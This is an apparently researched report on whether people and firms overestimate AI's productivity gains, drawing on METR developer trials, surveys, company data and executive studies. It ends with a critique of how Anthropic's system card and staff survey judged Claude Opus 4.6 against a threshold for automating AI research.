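Most participants in the experiments so far judged an AI they barely knew. Programmers who use AI in their daily work should be better at judging how it affects that work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in early 2025 with a randomised trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

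The 16 developers in the trial each contributed regularly to a large open-source project (software that anyone may read and help to write), and had worked on it for five years on average. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

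The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards estimated that it had cut their time by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 2 to 39 per cent longer. The developers had recorded these times themselves but still believed AI had made them faster, perhaps because nobody did the same task both with and without it and could compare the times.

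Their predictions of how long each task would take with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times, so they could tell fairly well which tasks would be long and were wrong mainly about AI's effect.

Screen recordings give some clues to the cause of the error. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, and work that feels easier may also feel quicker. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, researchers watched 14 programmers and attributed about a fifth of their actions involving a language model to a wish for instant gratification, though this was the observers' classification.

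Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Four concerned the setting. The developers knew their code very well, the projects were large, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that the work required. The fifth was overoptimism about AI. Developers could always decline to use AI, but they used it in about 84 per cent of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. If they had used it only where it saved time, being allowed to use it would not have slowed them down. Their overoptimism therefore led them to use AI where it slowed them down, unless they knowingly accepted slower work because it was more comfortable.

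METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered them money for accurate predictions. The economists expected AI to cut the time by 39 per cent and the machine-learning experts by 38 per cent. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies, while the economists were mostly academics and doctoral students, who had less reason to want AI to succeed. The economists' predictions should have been more accurate if wishful thinking had caused much of the error.

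### Why the slowdown is out of date

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. By then, many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task instead of suggesting a few lines. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Effect of AI on time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
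| First trial (16) | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second experiment, from the first trial (10) | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second experiment, new (47) | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect. But METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks most likely to benefit were missing. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

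Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 60 per cent of the time on three of them and 4 per cent on the other seven, so it saves 20.8 per cent overall. If the developer leaves those three tasks out of the experiment, it will find a saving of only 4 per cent. Unfinished tasks could have a similar effect. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

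This argument assumes that developers know where AI helps them most, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, adjusted for the missing people and tasks using values chosen to favour large gains, and estimated a 20 per cent speed-up.

METR also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably drove away some developers regardless of their views on AI. Others ran several agents at once and struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR therefore calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the improvement, although it thinks developers were probably benefiting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. The 19 per cent slowdown was found among experts using early-2025 tools on mature projects, and anyone who quotes it as a fact about today's AI is over-extrapolating from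 a failure.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

People can give both answers without contradicting themselves, because AI changes which tasks they do. METR (2026) explains this in a note on measuring productivity, with an engineer who has eight hours a day for two kinds of work. A document takes one hour and a pull request, which is a package of code changes submitted for review, takes five. The value of the day's work is

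value = √(documents × pull requests)

The engineer does best by spending four hours on documents and four on pull requests, which produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request. AI then reduces the time for a pull request to one hour, so the same eight hours produce four of each. That output would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the engineer can truthfully claim to be three times as fast. But the value of the output has risen from 1.8 to 4, a factor of 2.2, and the old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of eight, a factor of only 1.7.

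These invented figures are close to the survey's medians, so the gap between the reported speed and the reported value could arise without any bias. METR uses "Cadillac task" for work done only because AI has made it easy, such as building an interactive dashboard when a simple chart would have been enough. Such work seems to be common. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), engineers described much of their use of coding agents as exploration, or as tasks they would otherwise have put off. They reported saving a median of nine hours a week, but the question left out time spent dealing with colleagues' AI-generated material.

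It is harder to tell whether AI had really doubled the value of respondents' work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have corrected for the error in the first trial, or overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two more described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. There was too little information to judge the last two. METR picked these people for their extreme answers, so any errors among them are weak evidence about the median respondent.

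The sample may lean towards enthusiasts, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. Even in hindsight, the median respondent thought that AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. This estimate is not necessarily wrong, because most respondents did different work from the developers in the trial.

Transcripts of AI sessions are a less subjective source, though they have the same problem with changed tasks. METR (2026) used them to estimate that Claude Code made seven of its technical staff 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they gave it. The analyst considered this a soft upper limit on the productivity gain and thought the true gain was substantially lower.

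Enthusiasm for a tool is poor evidence that its users overestimate the time it saves. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of 2,898 engineers were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, though about 60 per cent said it saved them less than an hour a week.

### More code and slightly more software

Company records can measure output without asking people how productive they feel. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there. The average number of pull requests completed per active developer each month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

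To find out how much of the increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same over the same months. Their cautious estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, so either better AI models or something unrelated could have caused it. The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

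In code repositories started since 2022, a developer's output rose by 44 per cent after they adopted AI. In older repositories it rose by 12 per cent, which could be due to chance. This difference fits METR's first trial, where the projects were on average ten years old.

The executive's optimism was therefore largely justified, at least by the chosen measure. But the company was an unusually favourable place to try, with no limits on spending on AI tools, and the measure did not account for an important drawback, the decline in human review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviewers made up for much of this decline.

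The firm produced code faster and had people check it less. This may have been a sensible choice, because the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But that figure can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. A manager who tracked only completed pull requests would not have noticed the drop in checking.

Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report finishing a full day's work within minutes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced what happened to the extra code. They matched more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with developers who had been similarly active a year earlier. The estimated effects of using autocomplete and both newer kinds of agent shrink as the work gets closer to a finished product:

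| Measure of output | With AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks where people still do the work. Suppose a release takes one day of coding and three days of review, testing and packaging. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the total falls from 4 days to 3.1, and the developer can make only 29 per cent more releases. A developer who thinks mainly of the coding could sincerely report a tenfold gain.

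Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four online marketplaces. The number of new apps grew, but people's total use of them in the first three months after launch did not. The extra apps may be low quality, or users may need more time to find them. The data leave out software that companies build for themselves, where the benefits could be larger.

The choice of measure matters for AI developers too. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this increase would mean coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if each line were as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. In Demirer and colleagues' data, lines of code rose 17-fold while releases rose 1.3-fold, which is a reason to question the assumption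 that each line is as good and as concise as before.

### Confidence and accuracy among AI users

The same kind of error appears on tasks that take a minute or two. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,691 people on short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medallists. In one experiment, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them either alone or with a chatbot. People predicted that the chatbot would save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. Their predictions for working alone were about right, but tasks with the chatbot took 86 seconds instead of the predicted 43, and more than half of that time went on writing the prompt. On the easier tasks, the chatbot made people 10 seconds slower.

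Brief experience with the chatbot did not correct the belief that it was faster. After two tasks with it, participants were more inclined to believe this than those who had worked alone, and they chose the chatbot for 44.5 per cent of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent in the other group. Yu and colleagues did not test whether months of use would correct this.

AI can also make people surer of wrong answers. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. If both cases were equally common, average accuracy would rise by 5 points, so a little more confidence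 was justified. But participants also became more confident when the chatbot had misled them. They rejected far more of the wrong advice when they earned money for accuracy and learned immediately whether each answer was right, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Programmers seldom get such feedback on whether AI has saved them time.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0 per cent of questions correctly on their own and 49.8 per cent after seeing an AI's answer. When they then saw the AI's explanation as well, they became more confident but no more accurate.

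*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, found that novices were overconfident with or without AI, but less so with it. When they said they were 100 per cent confident, they scored on average about 0.45 out of 1 with AI and about 0.35 without it. AI can therefore improve calibration when it raises performance more than confidence.

Most of these studies did not test people who run companies. An exception is the experiment by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*. They showed about 300 managers and executives a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and asked each for a private forecast of the price a month later. The researchers then randomly assigned the participants either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT on their own, and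 asked for a new forecast.

Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to one another lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' new forecasts were less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion group's forecasts had become more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence (in this report's terms, overprecision).

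One share price over one month is weak evidence about accuracy. If Nvidia's shares had risen sharply, the same optimism would have looked like good judgement. Decimals in a forecast might show only that people had copied a number from the screen. The rise in optimism is stronger evidence, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the ChatGPT group started out wanting a higher price. But the optimism may have come from ChatGPT itself. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that when language models forecast share returns, they extend past trends too far, are too optimistic and give ranges that are too narrow. An executive who trusted such a forecast would look biased even with no wish for AI or Nvidia to succeed.

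### How much of the gap is bias

In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time, but their tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. They chose each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it, so a change in the tasks they chose cannot explain this error of 39 percentage points.

An earlier trial found an error in the opposite direction. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), freelance programmers using Copilot completed a small, self-contained task 56 per cent faster, but put their gain at only about 35 per cent. Moore and Healy's weighted average, from the report's first section, can produce both errors. Suppose people in both trials expected AI to save 30 per cent of their time, and gave that expectation a weight of 0.8 and their experience a weight of 0.2. Their estimates would then be:

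- METR's developers: 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × (−19) = 20 per cent
- Copilot users: 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 56 = 35 per cent

Two trials with different people and tasks cannot confirm this account, and its weights come from fitting it to their results. But it explains the results without motivated reasoning: people who can't see how long a task would have taken without AI may mostly report the gain they expected. In early 2025, programmers working on mature projects expected far too large a gain. By 2026, many programmers may have expected too small a gain, given what He and colleagues measured.

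The first trial shows a large misjudgement, but the survey's gap between speed and value could come entirely from people changing their tasks. Nobody measured what the survey's respondents produced, so we don't know how much of the twofold gain in value they reported is exaggeration. Little evidence suggests that wanting AI to succeed caused either gap. The economists did no better than the machine-learning experts, and Yu and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake though they had nothing to sell. But none of these studies randomly gave some people a stake in the result, so motivated reasoning could still have added to the errors.

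Overestimating the gains from AI could also favour a slower release. Anthropic has asked its staff how much its models speed up their work, partly to judge how far AI is accelerating AI research. If staff overstate the gain, the model will look more useful to customers, but it will also look closer to a capability threshold for automating research, which would be a reason to hold it back.

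## Company data and surveys on why executives adopt AI

Few chief executives take part in experiments, so researchers studying whether overconfidence affects their decisions usually look for signs of it in company records. The most common sign involves share options, which give an executive the right to buy the firm's shares at a fixed price until a certain date. An executive's salary and reputation already depend on the firm, so a cautious one would use valuable options early, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) examines the usual rule. It classes chief executives as overconfident if they keep an option into its last year when the shares are worth at least 40 per cent more than the option price, for example when they could pay $10 for a share worth $14.

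Executives may have reasons other than overconfidence to wait before exercising their options. Kaplan and colleagues point out that waiting postpones tax, that some executives can protect themselves against a fall in the share price by other means, and that some boards forbid them to exercise their options. An executive might also know that the shares are undervalued. To see what kind of people the rule classifies as overconfident, Kaplan and colleagues used a consulting firm's reports from four-hour interviews with more than 2,600 candidates for management jobs. Of these candidates, 67 later ran public companies, and nine of those held options long enough to count as overconfident.

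Those nine executives had scored lower than the others on listening, openness to criticism, analytical skill and general ability, which fits what psychologists have found about overconfident people. But they had also scored lower on moving fast, although Kaplan and colleagues expected them to score higher. This very small sample suggests that executives who exercise their stock options late might ignore a worrying test result, but it does not suggest that they are more inclined to rush.

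Another common sign of overconfidence is a profit forecast that turns out too high. In Kaplan and colleagues' data, chief executives who made such forecasts resembled those who held their options until late in several ways, including having lower general ability. Those who forecast a single figure instead of a range did not show the same pattern. Holding options late and forecasting too high therefore seem to reflect overestimation more than overprecision.

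### Overconfidence and AI in Chinese firms

A study of 1,788 Chinese listed firms from 2011 to 2020 links chief executives' overconfidence to AI use. The results reported here come from a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI consulting, which has the same title as the study, *Does CEO Overconfidence Facilitate or Hinder Corporate AI Application?* The study's main measure treats chief executives as overconfident when their firm's assets grow faster than its revenue, by the standards of its industry. The researchers measured AI use as the logarithm of the number of AI-related words in company documents. Greater overconfidence was associated with more AI-related words (coefficient 0.046), and the result was very unlikely to be due to chance.

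The researchers also tried a simpler measure, counting chief executives as overconfident if profits fell short of their forecast at least once during the period. The coefficient was then 0.056 on a logarithmic scale, so overconfident executives' firms used roughly 6 per cent more AI words than similar firms, for example 53 instead of 50.

Both measures have serious faults. A firm that buys servers and software for an AI project adds to its assets before it earns any revenue from them, so the project could make the chief executive look overconfident. A takeover or a large loan could have the same effect. The forecast measure may depend more on how many forecasts a firm published than on how confident its leader was. If unbiased executives forecast too high half the time, 97 per cent of them will do so at least once in five forecasts.

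The study used a two-way fixed effects model, which normally controls for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affect every firm in the same year. It cannot control for a change within one firm, such as a new strategy that brings both rapid expansion and more AI. The results don't show that the firms adopted too much AI, because the study did not compare what executives expected from AI with what they got.

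Jin, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Benefits of managerial overconfidence for corporate digital transformation*, found a similar link between overconfident management teams and wider use of digital technology in Chinese firms. They attribute the link to higher research spending.

### Talking about AI and using it

The Chinese overconfidence study measures a firm's AI use by counting AI words, but this count may instead measure how much the firm talks about AI. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a paper on AI washing, in which firms exaggerate their use of AI, notes that early researchers used much the same count to measure a firm's rhetoric. Later work compared the rhetoric with evidence of action, such as how many employees had AI-related jobs.

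*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) separated descriptions of current AI use from other mentions of AI in documents that large American companies filed with their financial regulator. A language model sorted 26,279 passages about AI, and an audit of 1,000 of them was used to correct for its errors. A passage counted as describing use only if it named an application the firm already had in operation, such as machine learning that routes customer requests. From 2017–2022 to 2023–2025, the number of AI passages per filing rose 6.3-fold, while the number describing current use rose 3.3-fold. The share describing use fell from about 26 to 13 per cent. Most of the additional passages were general or unclear remarks, and there was little growth in passages about plans or trials.

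Counting every mention of AI would therefore have made the growth in reported use look almost twice as large as it was. But reported use did grow, and mentions that don't report use may be sober warnings about AI's risks. Counting words can still help measure adoption. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) built a measure of adoption from annual reports and compared it with a survey that asked businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks. The two measures had a correlation of 0.76 across industries.

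That correlation shows that industries which write more about AI also tend to use it more, but not whether, within one industry, firms with overconfident chief executives use more AI than firms with cautious ones. That comparison matters for the Chinese study because an overconfident executive may well describe the same system at greater length. The study could then find a link between overconfidence and AI words even if both kinds of executive had bought identical systems.

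### Does overconfidence pay?

Overconfident executives might adopt more AI and be right to do so. A cautious manager may turn down a $10 million project with a 40 per cent chance of returning $30 million, because they could lose their job if it fails. The project would return $12 million on average, so the firm should accept it. An overconfident manager who mistakenly puts the chance at 60 per cent will make the right decision and accept it.

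Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found that from 1993 to 2003, firms with overconfident chief executives took on riskier projects and obtained more patents and patent citations for the same research spending. The advantage appeared only in innovative industries. In an earlier version of the paper, Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2010) reported that these firms did not have lower sales or returns on assets. Galasso and Simcoe (2010), in *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, found that the arrival of an overconfident chief executive was associated with a 25 to 35 per cent rise in patents, weighted by citations.

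Hirshleifer and colleagues concluded that their result was not mainly due to innovative firms preferring to hire confident leaders, because it held when they removed executives who had only recently joined. Their result is harder to reconcile with Kaplan and colleagues' interviews, in which the executives who held options late scored lower on creativity, although nine people are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

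Li and Zhang (2022), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Innovation Outcomes*, report a similar benefit in China between 2009 and 2016, but only in firms not owned by the state and only in areas of technology new to the firm. Their measure of overconfidence is much weaker. Chief executives get one point for each of five traits: being younger than average, being male, having a degree, having a business education and chairing the board. Those who score four or five count as overconfident, and they make up 47 per cent of the sample. Li and Zhang argue that a business education makes executives less overconfident, yet they add a point for it. Their result may mean only that younger, better-educated chief executives who also chair the board tend to run more inventive firms.

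Guan and Wang (2024), in *Do CEO overconfidence and demographic characteristics moderate the effect of R&D investment*, studied Chinese listed companies and found that overconfident chief executives earned lower returns on research spending. This need not contradict the patent studies, because more patents do not always bring more profit. A cautious firm might spend $10 million on research and get ten patents worth $12 million in total, while an overconfident one spends $20 million and gets 22 patents worth $21 million. The second firm gets more patents per dollar but a much lower return. Guan and Wang also found that overconfidence reduced returns less when the executive was young. Youth is one of the traits Li and Zhang use to identify overconfidence.

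Fitting an outside supplier's AI into every department may also be more like a takeover than a research project. Hirshleifer and colleagues cite evidence that investors react worse to takeovers by overconfident chief executives, and suggest that such executives overestimate how well they can control a wider business. Jin and colleagues cite a study in which firms with overconfident managers gained less innovation from digital technology, apparently because they expanded too far. Even where overconfidence benefits a firm, these studies do not measure whether its decisions harm anyone else.

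### Fear of falling behind

*IBM's CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries, in which 64 per cent acknowledged that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. The question behind this widely quoted figure was about "some technologies", so executives who had been careful about AI but rushed into other systems could have agreed. Only 37 per cent thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology. Half said that the pace of recent investment had left them with disconnected systems, which suggests that haste caused problems.

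IBM sells AI and advice on how to use it. In the study's foreword, IBM's vice chairman tells leaders who aren't using AI that they have made "a conscious business decision not to compete". A survey in which most executives say they fear falling behind helps IBM promote that message, though that doesn't mean the answers are false.

The fear could reflect a status motive or an accurate forecast that customers will leave, and IBM's question cannot distinguish the two. Either can make firms copy one another, as in Abrahamson and Rosenkopf's bandwagon model. Researchers could try to tell the two explanations apart by looking at which systems firms buy. An executive who mainly wants to look modern should favour AI that outsiders can see, such as a chatbot on the firm's website, while one who fears losing customers to a cheaper rival should be just as keen on software they can't see, such as a warehouse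 scheduler.

A survey by researchers at two regional Federal Reserve banks and Duke University, who don't sell AI, suggests less of a rush to adopt it. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from 734 finance executives near the end of 2025. The median firm with under 500 workers expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median larger firm $300,000. Firms that had not invested mostly cited immature technology, uncertain capabilities, untrained staff or privacy concerns. These budgets make adoption look cautious, but spending is a poor guide to risk. A firm could use a cheap subscription to screen every job applicant, and the applicants would bear most of the harm from its mistakes.

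### Leaders trust AI more than their staff do

In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers who used AI in their jobs. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8 per cent of executives and 34.8 per cent of managers trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3 per cent of other employees. The sample included only 503 executives, so the small difference between executives and managers could easily be due to chance, but the gap between these two groups and other employees is too large to be due to chance.

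*Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) cites earlier research by SAP in which 74 per cent of executives trusted AI more than colleagues or friends for business advice. SAP sells business software, and its question was worded differently from Charter's, so the two percentages do not show a trend.

Trusting AI over one's own judgement is a mistake only if that judgement is better. Brian Elliott, who helped lead the Charter research, told Batchelder that AI does well at summaries and general answers, which make up much of a leader's work, while employees need specifics, where AI is weaker. If so, executives and employees could both be right about how well AI handles their own tasks. But leaders may wrongly assume that it handles everyone else's tasks as well as theirs. Elliott told Peck about technology executives who build a prototype with AI over a weekend and then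 expect their teams to turn it quickly into a working product, without appreciating how much harder that is.

Executives were also 3.3 times as likely as employees to use AI output that they doubted, although more of them said they usually or always checked it (81 per cent, compared with 71 per cent of employees). Elliott thinks this is because executives are less afraid that a mistake will cost them their job. If so, the cause is an incentive, not a bias, because someone who uses an answer while doubting it has not deceived themselves about its quality.

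Batchelder also reports that 85 per cent of executives were at least somewhat optimistic about AI's overall effect on the organisation, compared with 56 per cent of employees. Motivated reasoning could affect either group, since employees may fear that AI will take their jobs and executives mostly do not. The two groups might also expect the same results, such as a smaller workforce, but disagree about whether they are good. Charter asked people only what they trust. As Peck notes, its survey does not show whether executives follow AI's advice when they make important decisions.

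Baslandze and colleagues come closer to checking leaders' beliefs against results. They asked finance executives how much AI had changed output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and the number of employees. They then calculated the productivity gain implied by the answers about revenue and employees.

| Productivity gain from AI | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, firms with under 500 workers | 1.7% | 3.0% |
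| Reported, larger firms | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Implied by revenue and staffing, all firms | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The executives therefore reported a gain in 2025 about three times as large as their other answers implied. Baslandze and colleagues think the likely reason is that revenue takes time to reflect the gain. Staff may already be working faster while the firm is still learning to turn the extra work into sales, and some improvements in quality do not yet appear in revenue. They note that the gains reported for 2025 are close to those implied for 2026, which would fit a one-year lag in revenue.

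But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives. If they were too optimistic about AI, they would probably overestimate next year's revenue as well, and the figures would still match. Actual 2026 revenue would be a better but imperfect test. If AI makes every firm in an industry faster, competition may lower prices enough that revenue per worker does not rise, even though the executives were right about output.

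### Carrying on after poor results

The chief executives in IBM's survey said that only 25 per cent of their AI initiatives had delivered the expected return over the previous few years, and only 16 per cent had spread across the whole firm. Yet they expected the growth rate of their AI investment to more than double within two years, which looks like escalation of commitment.

There are other explanations. A project can fall short of its expected return and still make money. A few successes can also pay for many failures. If four projects cost $1 million each and one returns $6 million, the firm gains $2 million even though the other three failed. And because AI was improving quickly, a failure with an older model was weak evidence about a newer one.

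Disappointing returns also do not prove that the original plans were biased. The University of Hong Kong surveyed more than 100 senior executives in mainland China and Hong Kong, and nearly half said that their AI initiatives had returned less than expected. The university attributes this partly to over-optimistic business cases. But optimist selection can happen among a firm's proposals, just as it can among developers. Suppose a firm receives 100 proposals, each worth $1 million, but half are estimated at $1.5 million and half at $0.5 million. If it funds only those estimated above $1.2 million, it will choose the 50 overestimated ones, and all of them will disappoint. To show a bias, researchers would also need the estimates for the rejected proposals.

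None of these surveys isolates the effect of money already spent. A study that did would resemble Staw's experiment on failing divisions, but with real executives. Researchers could compare firms where the executive who approved an AI project retired for unrelated reasons with similar firms where that executive stayed. If successors cancelled more of the projects with poor prospects, escalation would be a likely cause of the difference. Successors might also cancel projects to make their mark, so it would help to check whether they cancelled promising ones just as readily.

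Past spending may put less pressure on managers to continue with AI than with the older software projects that Keil and colleagues studied. Baslandze and colleagues found that subscriptions, services and training made up 65 per cent of AI spending in smaller firms and 54 per cent in larger ones. A firm that cancels a subscription does not leave a half-built system behind, so its managers have less reason to feel that spending more will justify what they have already spent. Backing out is harder once the firm has dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

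## Records of how AI developers judged their own models before release

Some developers publish their reasons for releasing an AI system, while firms that buy one rarely explain their decision. Developers give these reasons mainly in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what they concluded. System cards come closer than laboratory experiments to real release decisions by people with a product to sell. But the developer writes them, so outsiders seldom learn what it left out.

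Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an unusually full record. Anthropic published several details that weakened its own case, and METR later examined part of the reasoning using unpublished documents.

### Tests that no longer ruled anything out

One of Anthropic's capability thresholds is the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. A model that could do this might speed up AI research, and so bring forward other dangers from AI. Anthropic had designed automated tests to rule the threshold out. A model that failed them clearly could not do the job, while one that passed might or might not be able to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows Opus 4.6 passing most of them. Four of the results were:

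| Test | Anthropic's limit | Opus 4.6's result |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times faster (427 with experimental supporting software) |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times faster |
| Small research projects | Score of 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Writing a compiler, harder cases | 90% correct | 66% correct |

Anthropic accepted that most of the tests no longer provided useful evidence. It called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and relied mainly on a survey of its own staff.

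### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic surveyed 16 technical employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It explained that several of them had given other answers that conflicted with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. It reported that all five had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic's published result was that none of the 16 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

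Later that month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) used the survey as the main evidence for a broader claim, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in how the survey supported this claim.

The most serious problem was that the lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent, which is far from a very low risk, they would all have ticked that box, and the company could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1 per cent, or letting people write in a number.

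Staff could also tell the survey's purpose from its wording. Anthropic named the stricter safeguards that the model might need in the title, and told staff in the opening line that their answers would help decide whether those safeguards applied. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could nudge people towards rating the model as less capable, but considered it a minor issue. Another minor issue was that Anthropic left out the word "modest" when it reported the result. The question was about "modest" improvements to the supporting software, so someone who thought the model could do the job only after a major improvement would have been right to answer "unlikely".

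One of the five employees whom Anthropic contacted again never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". It had counted the missing answer as a no, which METR considered inaccurate. The correct result was that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent, some only after a follow-up conversation, and one gave no usable answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

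Sixteen people is also a small sample. If 17 per cent of all technical staff believed the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would have about a 5 per cent chance of including none of them.

### Checking only the unwelcome answers

Contacting only the five people whose answers implied more danger resembles an example from the start of this report, in which a team accepts a good safety result but reruns a bad one. Such follow-up can still make a survey more accurate. Suppose 100 employees answer, 20 of them believe that the model can do the job, and a tenth of each side answer wrongly because they misread the question. 18 believers and 8 sceptics will say yes. Interviewing those 26 people removes the 8 mistakes and leaves 18, which is closer to the true figure of 20. But the check can only lower the count, because nobody interviews the two believers who said no by mistake. If a third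 of the 18 also back down when a colleague questions them, the count falls to 12.

METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these five employees, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

Anthropic's earlier surveys had concentrated on employees who used its models heavily, but for this one it also chose people from general research and maintenance roles. Anthropic argued that heavy users' jobs may be unusually easy to automate, though it acknowledged that people with little experience of a model cannot judge it well. The change probably lowered the model's apparent ability, but it may have made the estimate more accurate.

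Anthropic made other choices that favoured caution. It tested several versions of the model from different stages of training and counted the highest score any of them achieved. It also published the original split of 11, three and two, without which outsiders could not have questioned the "none of 16" figure.

### Inadequate evidence for a probably correct conclusion

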